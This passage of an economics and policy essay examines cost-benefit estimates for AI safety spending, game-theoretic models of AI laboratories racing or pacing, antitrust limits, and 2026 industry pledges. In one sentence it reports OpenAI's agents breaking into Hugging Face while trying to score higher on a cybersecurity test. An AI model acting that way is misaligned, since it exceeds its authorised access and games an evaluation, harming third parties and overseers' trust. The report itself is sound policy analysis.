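The finding on ozone survived because the country that had to lead would gain even by acting alone, and because the benefits still exceeded the costs when calculated with opponents' cost estimates. Few findings have a margin that wide. Later events also supported the finding, since by the time Sunstein wrote, countries had cut emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95 per cent, and the substitutes had cost less than the EPA expected.

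A finding that the world as a whole would gain is much less likely to lead to action, because no government answers to the world. It can still do so if negotiators use part of the gain to make participation worthwhile for countries that would otherwise refuse. The Montreal fund served this purpose. It had received about $2.5 billion by 2009, a tiny fraction of what other countries' participation was worth to the United States.

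Two treaties are not enough to show which of Montreal's advantages was essential, because Montreal had nearly all of them at once, but a third case helps a little. In 2009 Policy Exchange published Barrett's proposal to take hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, out of the general climate talks and phase them out under an agreement like Montreal. Governments added them to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, again with later deadlines for developing countries. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022, although it did not meet the condition senators had unanimously set for climate treaties 25 years earlier.

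## Cost-benefit studies of AI safety measures

Sceptics in the Reagan administration lost the argument over ozone partly because the benefits of a treaty exceeded the costs even on industry's figures. No cost-benefit estimate for AI safety is that secure, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, whereas doctors had long counted skin cancers. Economists have to start from experts' guesses about how likely a catastrophe is, then assume how much a safety measure would help.

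### What a 1 per cent risk is worth

The most direct estimate comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). It starts from the value American agencies place on a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or about 12 per cent of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The calculation includes only people alive today, not future generations.

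The $100,000 is the most that it would be worth paying to remove the entire risk. Jones built a model to work out how much to spend when money removes only part of it. A person divides income between consumption c and safety spending x so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the risk that AI kills everyone, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar adds no more in expected future life than it takes from present enjoyment. Spending reduces the risk according to

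δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove at all, and α is how effective the money is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent and φ is a half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which takes the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The danger comes once, after ten years.

With these numbers, Jones recommends spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

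These recommendations look too high. Spending 15.8 per cent a year would remove only a third of the risk, while removing all of it would be worth only 12 per cent. For several of Jones's recommendations, the table compares the cost per American, at today's GDP, with the value of the reduction in risk at $10 million a life.

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP | Cost per person over ten years | Risk removed (percentage points) | Worth per person |
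| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | $134,000 | 0.33 | $33,000 |
| Initial risk of 2%, not 1% | 23.2% | $197,000 | 0.80 | $80,000 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk, not 50% | 20.8% | $177,000 | 0.61 | $61,000 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | $50,000 | 0.07 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, not 50% | 12.5% | $106,000 | 0.43 | $43,000 |

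The discrepancy seems to come from the units. After adjusting for age and discounting, the model values the rest of a life at about 120 times one year's consumption. It then weighs this against ten years of consumption as if they were a single year. If all ten years are counted in full, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, because a dollar spent on safety produces only about 40 cents of benefit.

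This does not refute the case for spending, but the case now depends on assuming a higher risk or giving some weight to future generations. With consistent units, the model recommends spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent if it is 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. He presented a risk of 1 per cent as a cautious assumption that was already sufficient. On his own figures for effectiveness, a risk that low justifies spending only if future generations are given some weight, in which case it would justify a few per cent of GDP.

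Those figures may be too pessimistic. Annual US GDP is about $29 trillion, and the first few billion dollars might achieve far more per dollar than the average if spent on the most promising research.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would do if AI could raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. In their baseline, the planner would build such AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28 per cent. If nobody could stop its development, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a risk of about 1 per cent. But that figure is for complete safety, which no available amount of spending would achieve, so like Jones's $100,000 it is an upper limit on what safety is worth. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment "colossal" and note that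 only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, though publications are a poor measure of spending.

### Compute and delay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has written two papers on a more specific measure called pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. He takes his risk figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, humanity has a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during an 18-month period. The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task.

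*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk below about 1 per cent and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. The deadline represents the time a rival country would need to catch up, about a year, but Gan does not model the rival's choices.

Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving and 17.2 months in total. The regulator can allow 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes for any policy to keep both promises.

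One policy that comes close to this limit is to do the safety work first. The laboratory stops capability research and puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that delays this path by a year can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety.

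If safety research is only just productive enough for a version of this policy to work, that version cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 7.5 months of preparation are enough and customers lose only 4.1 per cent over five years.

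Gan does not measure lost services and catastrophe in the same units, so this is not yet a cost-benefit analysis, but they can be roughly converted. If AI services in those five years are worth as much as the entire American economy is today, losing 13 per cent of them would cost each American about $55,000. At $10 million a life, that is equivalent to a 0.55-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. The scenario reduces risk by more than a hundred times that amount. Even if the risk at full speed were only 1 per cent, cutting it by the same proportion would remove about 0.9 points and still be worth the cost.

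At a 1 per cent risk, Gan's scenario supports an expensive measure, while Jones's baseline, in consistent units, supports no spending at all. The main reason is that they make different assumptions about how much safety research reduces the risk. Jones assumes that spending a full year of GDP on it removes a quarter of the risk. In Gan's scenario, a single laboratory halves the danger every 2.9 months by devoting all its computing power to it. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys, and his scenario relies on one group's judgement. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement, though nobody has yet found a way to observe this effect directly.

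The other paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines whether computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. It starts with a laboratory that uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. Taking more from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays every later model, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait.

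In the main comparison, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Moving the computing power for those services into safety, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, it falls to 14 per cent.

The cheaper source of computing power depends on what the laboratory can do with its research computers once development ends. If it can use them to serve customers straight away, every month of delay is expensive, so the computing power should come from customers' share. If it can't, some should also come from capability research. Gan also finds that research is the cheaper source when it already uses more than about 64 per cent of the total. One laboratory's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending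 went to purposes other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the better policy is to take computing power from research, but this slows the laboratory down, so its managers have the most reason to resist it.

### Research programmes, accidents and containment

Break-even analysis would have suited acid rain policy in 1990, and it also works for safety programmes whose benefits nobody can estimate. RAND, an American research institute, has applied it to a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026) describes the study as testing whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

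Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and each life is valued at $10 million. The programme must then save 1,000 lives in expectation to break even. The United States has about 340 million people, so lowering the chance that AI kills them all by three in a million would be enough. If the only danger is instead an accident that would cost $100 billion, the programme must lower its probability by 10 percentage points.

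Under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about one in a million, which is too little to justify the cost. Under assumptions closer to Gan's, the benefits could easily exceed the cost. That sum would be large by the standards of public research but small compared with private investment. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts US federal spending on all non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, and American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024.

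RAND has also applied the method to lesser accidents. In October 2025, it published a report on when different ways of preventing, limiting or responding to AI risks would justify their cost. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites earlier scenarios in which single incidents cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. He expects accidents to become routine as companies connect AI agents to already complicated systems, and suggests that frequent accidents could offset much of AI's benefit.

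Jackson's argument matters for bargaining because it concerns the adopter's own interest. A country or company that can withstand AI accidents keeps more of the gains from using AI, and could overtake a rival that adopted it earlier. Backup systems, emergency plans and limits on what agents may do can therefore benefit the party that adopts them, whatever others do. By contrast, a laboratory that delays a dangerous model bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others.

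The cost of keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile groups changes over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND framework, compares what a capability is worth to each actor with what it costs to acquire. As hardware and algorithms improve, the acquisition cost falls and more actors find the capability worth having, so controls can weaken even if no government relaxes them.

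If a dangerous model costs $1 billion to reproduce and the cost halves every year, a group willing to pay $30 million can afford it after about five years. An export control that doubles the cost delays the group by one year. Doubling the cost again adds only one more year, while the number of groups to watch keeps growing. Sytsma concludes that governments should use the time to build defences and to control the scarce materials that someone would need to cause harm with a model's help. The value of an export control therefore depends on what a government does with the time it gains, just as the value of a delay depends on safety research.

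| Measure | What the studies say about its cost | What they say about its effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety spending in general | Jones: a share of GDP | Assumed |
| More computing power for safety research | Gan: 11.5% of customers' services over 18 months | Taken from one group's judgements |
| Delay to meet a risk ceiling | Gan: 4.1–13% of services over five years | Taken from the same judgements |
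| National research programme | RAND: a range of assumptions | Break-even analysis |
| Export controls and cloud access rules | Sytsma: enforcement grows harder as more actors want access | A limited gain in time |
| Testing and outside audits | No separate estimate | No separate estimate |
| Protecting models from theft | No separate estimate | No separate estimate |

Testing and audits are among the measures governments could most easily require, yet these studies do not price them separately. Gan counts testing as part of safety research, and his ceiling relies on outside assessors who can measure the monthly risk. Opponents of AI regulation, including scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, emphasise the cost of compliance, such as the hours engineers and lawyers spend on reports and audits. Those hours are much easier to count than catastrophes avoided.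 But neither a compliance cost alone nor Jones's $100,000 can show whether a particular rule or safety programme is worthwhile.

### What waiting could cost

Delay may also lead to more deaths. About three million Americans die each year. If advanced AI led to medicines that prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 300,000 more deaths. To make up for them, the delay would have to reduce the risk of everyone dying by about 0.09 percentage points. The people saved by new medicines would be older than average, so counting years of life instead of lives would lower this figure.

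Medical benefits matter more than economic growth in these cost-benefit calculations. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones in which very fast growth outweighs the risk of extinction only if people still value extra income highly as they get richer, or expect to live much longer. Someone already rich gains little from more money but would still value another 20 years of life.

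Faster development could even reduce the total risk. Suppose humanity faces a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year until some future technology makes it safe. The total risk is 26 per cent if that takes 30 years, but 14 per cent if it takes 15. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have used this kind of argument to suggest that it may be best to hurry through a dangerous period.

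Whether it applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates the risk of having a dangerous model in use, which grows every month, from the risk of building a more powerful one, which is the same however long the work takes. Slowing down increases the first risk without reducing the second, so a delay in which nobody does extra safety research could leave people less safe as well as poorer. This is a good argument against a simple pause, but not against one that moves the computing power into safety work.

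### Can anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can price fire insurance because thousands of similar houses have burned, but there is no comparable record for AI and no established theory from which to calculate the odds. The estimates therefore rest on people's opinions, and someone who forecasts elections well may not be able to forecast an unprecedented event.

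Estimates of the danger from AI vary so widely that an analyst can get almost any result by choosing among them. Growiec and Prettner take 1 per cent to represent the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is small. The median researcher in the survey Jones used said 5 or 10 per cent, and the AI Futures Project's example uses 75 per cent.

Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that people accept large costs to avoid disaster "even if the probability is 1%", so they need not believe it is 90 per cent to want action. People do accept such costs to avoid other risks of death, but this does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that anyone can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent risk.

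Break-even analysis gives a better answer because it requires judging only whether a measure reduces the risk by more than some minimum. That minimum depends heavily on the measure's cost. The figures below again value a life at $10 million and count only deaths in the United States.

| Measure | Cost per American | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A $10 billion research programme | $29 | 0.0003 percentage points |
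| 1% of GDP a year for ten years | $8,500 | 0.085 percentage points |
| Loss of 13% of AI services for five years, if they are worth as much as today's GDP | $55,000 | 0.55 percentage points |

Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1 per cent could support the research programme if it removed even a three-hundredth of that risk, but would have to reject the large delay, which would cost more than removing the entire risk is worth. Unreliable probabilities are therefore a much stronger objection to expensive measures than to cheap ones.

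The problem remains for cheap measures, though. About 2,900 programmes costing $10 billion each would use up a year's GDP, and people can imagine at least that many disasters. If reducing the risk of a disaster by three in a million is enough to justify a programme, each one might pass when considered alone. Supporters of a programme should therefore have to give some reason to think it works, such as an experiment in which it made a current model less likely to deceive its users.

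Leaving uncertain benefits out of a cost-benefit study is no more neutral than including rough estimates of them, as the early studies of acid rain showed. This applies equally to the medical benefits of faster AI development. An analyst who includes guesses on one side of the calculation has to include them on the other.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think governments should not give enormous weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, because that would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today. They are probably right that ordinary analysis is enough to justify cheap AI safety measures. The correction to Jones's figures suggests that counting only the present generation leaves much less room for error when measures cost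 several per cent of GDP.

### How American agencies review a rule

If a federal agency wrote a safety rule for frontier AI, it would have to produce some of these estimates itself. A 1993 order by President Clinton requires agencies to send each significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House's budget office, before publishing it. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency must estimate its costs and benefits and compare the rule with alternatives. The office can ask for changes or send the rule back. After this review, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and submits the final version for another review.

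The order requires benefits to "justify" costs, which is a looser test than requiring them to exceed costs in dollars. An agency may describe benefits it cannot price, and some laws forbid it from considering costs. A rule that cost $100 million a year would break even if it prevented ten deaths a year, or if it reduced the annual chance of everyone in the country dying by one in 34 million. An agency that wanted to regulate AI could therefore easily produce a favourable estimate, and the reviewers would have good reason to distrust it.

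Presidents also change the rules of the review. In 2023 President Biden raised the $100 million threshold to $200 million, and his budget office lowered the standard discount rate to 2 per cent. President Trump reversed both changes in 2025, restoring guidance from 2003 that uses rates of 3 and 7 per cent. Preventing a loss of $100 20 years from now is worth $67 today at 2 per cent and $26 at 7 per cent. Trump also extended the review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which had been exempt.

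Another of his 2025 orders matters more for a new safety rule. It requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each one they add, and to offset the cost of new rules with savings elsewhere. The offset ignores benefits, so a rule that cost $100 million would need the same savings whether it was worth $10 billion or nothing. A favourable cost-benefit finding would therefore not be enough to get an AI safety rule through.

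In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty. Reducing fine particles accounts for almost all the estimated benefit of the acid rain programme, and the evidence that they kill people is far stronger than any evidence about AI catastrophe. An agency that wanted to leave the benefits of AI safety out of its calculations could cite uncertainty too, with more justification.

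In 2008, the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence on cost-benefit analysis of regulation. They found that the analyses were often poor, and little evidence that they had substantially improved regulatory decisions. The best-known exception is an analysis from the 1980s that helped persuade the Reagan administration to remove lead from petrol faster.

Cost-benefit analysis may influence decisions even though there is little evidence that it does. Officials who know that reviewers will examine a rule may drop a bad idea before anyone outside the agency hears of it, and Swedish planners seem to have cut the costs of their roads in a similar way. The analysis is also cheap. A $1 million study of a rule involving $1 billion pays for itself if it improves the outcome by 0.1 per cent.

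The review covers only rules that federal agencies write. Congress and the states can pass AI laws without a cost-benefit analysis, and a president can negotiate an agreement with other countries or with the laboratories without one. A laboratory that decides to delay or release a model doesn't have to show anyone its estimates of the costs and benefits.

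## Bargaining between AI laboratories

Before a laboratory's managers delay a model, they have to guess what their rivals will do. If the others carry on, the laboratory may lose customers while making the world hardly any safer. In 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories said they wanted to slow down, preferably together.

### A game for two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B can each delay their next model. Each delay costs the delaying laboratory 4 in lost sales. It also lowers the risk of a disaster that would ruin both companies, and that reduction in risk is worth 3 to A, 3 to B and 10 to everyone else.

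| | A | B | Everyone else | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A delays | −1 | +3 | +10 | +12 |
| Only B delays | +3 | −1 | +10 | +12 |
| Both delay | +2 | +2 | +20 | +24 |

The world does best if both delay, and so do the two laboratories taken together. But A loses 4 by delaying and gains only 3, so it is better off racing whether B races (0 instead of −1) or delays (3 instead of 2). B reasons the same way, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI industry in July. The countries that fish for mackerel face the same incentives. A fine of slightly more than 1 for racing would make both laboratories delay.

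Now suppose that most of the danger comes from whichever model is most advanced. One laboratory's delay then achieves little, because the other builds the dangerous model anyway. Let a single delay be worth 1 to each laboratory, and let two delays be worth 6 to each. The table shows A's gain or loss in both cases.

| | Each delay lowers the risk equally | Risk falls mostly when both delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
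| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| A delays, B races | −1 | −3 |
| A races, B delays | +3 | +1 |
| Both delay | +2 | +2 |

The right-hand column shows an assurance game. A prefers to delay if B delays, because 2 is better than 1, and to race if B races. Once both delay, neither wants to switch to racing, so nobody has to fine them, but each has to trust the other. If A thinks B will delay with probability p, delaying is worth 5p − 3 to A on average and racing is worth p, so A should delay only if p is above 75 per cent.

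Laboratories in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty, while those in an assurance game need a reliable way to check on each other. In either game, a laboratory would delay alone if its own delay saved it more than 4, perhaps because an accident would drive away its customers.

### When two firms can pace each other

These tables assume that each laboratory decides once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it races and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival races.

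The result depends on the yearly risk of disaster when the firms race. The right-hand column gives an invented example in which α is 30 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed.

| Outcome | Yearly risk | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible | below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 5% |
| Either racing or pacing can last | between the two limits | 5–15% |
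| Pacing can last, but always racing cannot | above (1 − g)α | above 15% |

If both firms in the example slow down to keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year. If both race, profits grow by 10 per cent a year until a disaster occurs. Both firms therefore prefer racing together to slowing down together unless the risk of disaster is at least 5 per cent a year. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 15 points of growth, so it will do this only if the risk exceeds 15 per cent a year. If the risk is between 5 and 15 per cent, each firm can deter the other from racing by slowing down for as long as the other does and racing forever if the other starts to race.

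In this model, firms can pace each other whenever pacing is more profitable for both, but they count only their own profits. At a disaster risk of 4 per cent a year, the two firms would race even if the disaster would kill everyone and each person valued avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death at $100,000 (Jones's estimate).

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety research advanced at 80 per cent of top speed in the example, the limits would fall to 2 and 6 per cent, because a firm would gain less by moving faster than safety research.

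Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they release it. At intermediate risks, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is short enough, since a firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival notices. In the example, with profits discounted at 20 per cent a year, pacing could last with up to about eight months of secrecy at a yearly risk of 6 per cent, and up to about four years at 10 per cent. Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory could shorten the hidden period, but they would make no difference at yearly risks below 5 per cent, where both firms want to race anyway.

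### Three laboratories and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less optimistic, mainly because each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and then keeps to it. In the scenario, which Gan also used in his earlier papers, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all.

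| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Months to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One almost stops, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | – | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
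| Four laboratories race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

One laboratory that almost stops achieves 27 per cent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. To see why none of them volunteers, add up the monthly risks over the whole period and call the total the cumulative hazard. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

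Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start raises the chance of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the laboratories' total potential gains. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ of 7.5 per cent and π of a half, the sum is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, no laboratory gains on another, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by only 0.25 percentage points.

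Gan assumed that laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then chose κ to produce that split, so the result doesn't prove that laboratories race because of the prize. The result also depends on the 75 per cent risk. At 25 per cent, a racing laboratory requires a reduction of only 1.7 points, and below about 12 per cent no value of κ fits the assumed race.

The common rule seems an implausible description of what companies want. Gan chose it to maximise their joint value, but it would have them spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability research. He leaves out competition from abroad and the revenue they earn from customers along the way. Managers who reject anything close to a halt may have these factors in mind, or may believe the risk is far below 75 per cent.

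Gan finds one way to slow the race without a rule. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that the common rule would set. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, and Gan does not model what they would do.

In Gan's model, a promise to slow down cannot last, because a laboratory gains by breaking it and the others do not retaliate, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can last if the others notice a breach soon enough. In practice, much therefore depends on how well laboratories can see what their rivals are doing.

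### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added a provision to its safety policy that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, and to check that doing so did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

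Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to promise to halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had retreated from this promise. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

Conditional promises could help in an assurance game, where each side wants to delay if the other does. But OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival without obliging it to raise them to match a careful one. If every laboratory had such a clause, the least careful one could start an industry-wide decline in standards.

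In June Anthropic suggested the opposite condition, a slowdown or pause that the leading laboratories would join. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company also wanted the laboratories to have a credible way to show that they had slowed. Anthropic did not say how they would show this, and a single laboratory could prevent such a pause by refusing to join.

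### From the July letter to the White House accord

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to coordinate later, not for an immediate slowdown. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that laboratories had to coordinate to slow down to survive.

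On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he proposed that laboratories give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and that they agree on safety standards and limits on speed with help from democratic governments. He also wanted an international agreement including China.

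Berkowitz (2026) describes the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They all came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that laboratories needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

A laboratory's statements in favor of slowing down are weak evidence of what it will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory that intends to race still wants its rivals to slow down, so it has reason to praise a slowdown. The same is true in the assurance game, where A gains 1 if it races while B delays and nothing if both race.

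Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. This was the most useful early step if secrecy is the main obstacle, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it did not limit how fast any laboratory could develop AI, and thezvi argues that laboratories have since withheld full employee-like access from evaluators, partly to protect their intellectual property.

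On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company is to

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unauthorised access to other systems,
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works,
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator,
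- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that companies need not use the same auditor or testing method.

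The government added dates at a meeting with the companies on Thursday 3 December. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes the meeting as setting safety deadlines. According to The Standard, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date.

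The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. Audits could still push laboratories to put more computing power into safety. If every laboratory raised safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in his scenario would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories would offset part of the gain by moving faster in response to the lower risk. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

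Companies had reasons to sign the accord that had little to do with Gan's model. Their prospects without an agreement were getting worse. Berkowitz reports that members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. The accord cost little and let each company choose its own auditor, which made it much better for them than the laws they might otherwise have faced.

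### Antitrust law

The usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma is an enforceable contract. A and B would agree that whoever raced must pay the other, and both would delay. In the United States such a contract might be illegal, because competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge many other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

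An agreement between laboratories to delay model releases could raise antitrust concerns because it resembles a restriction on output. The car industry provides a precedent. In 1969, the Justice Department brought an antitrust case accusing carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled and promised not to conspire in this way.

Safety may not be much of a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable and left such arguments to Congress. Laboratories that agreed to slow down could therefore lose in court even if they showed that the benefits to society far exceeded the costs.

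The law leaves room for several kinds of cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and to the development of technical standards. Laboratories that notify the authorities of a joint research venture risk only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose a lawsuit. Laboratories can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, and any of them can slow down on its own.

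Altman was therefore probably right that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption to deal with safety through evaluators, shared tests and research. An agreement on how fast to develop AI is legally riskier. Gan cites a law firm that says even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. A public offer to slow down if rivals do could also attract the Federal Trade Commission's attention, since it has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition.

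An exemption would also carry risks, because companies that meet to discuss how fast to develop models could also discuss what to charge for them. Gan thinks the law could allow agreements on research speed while banning agreements on prices, though he doesn't claim to have shown that this would be harmless. If Congress or an agency set the speed limit instead, laboratories would not need an agreement among themselves.

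### The essays of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for such a law. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. Public agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block the training or release of any whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Laboratories would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

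A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They complained that OpenAI increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This is the problem in an assurance game, where companies would delay if they were sure that the others would too.

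OpenAI suggested comparing laboratories by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and began publishing its own figures. *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language news report from Diario TI, reports OpenAI's chief scientist's admission that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored a limit.

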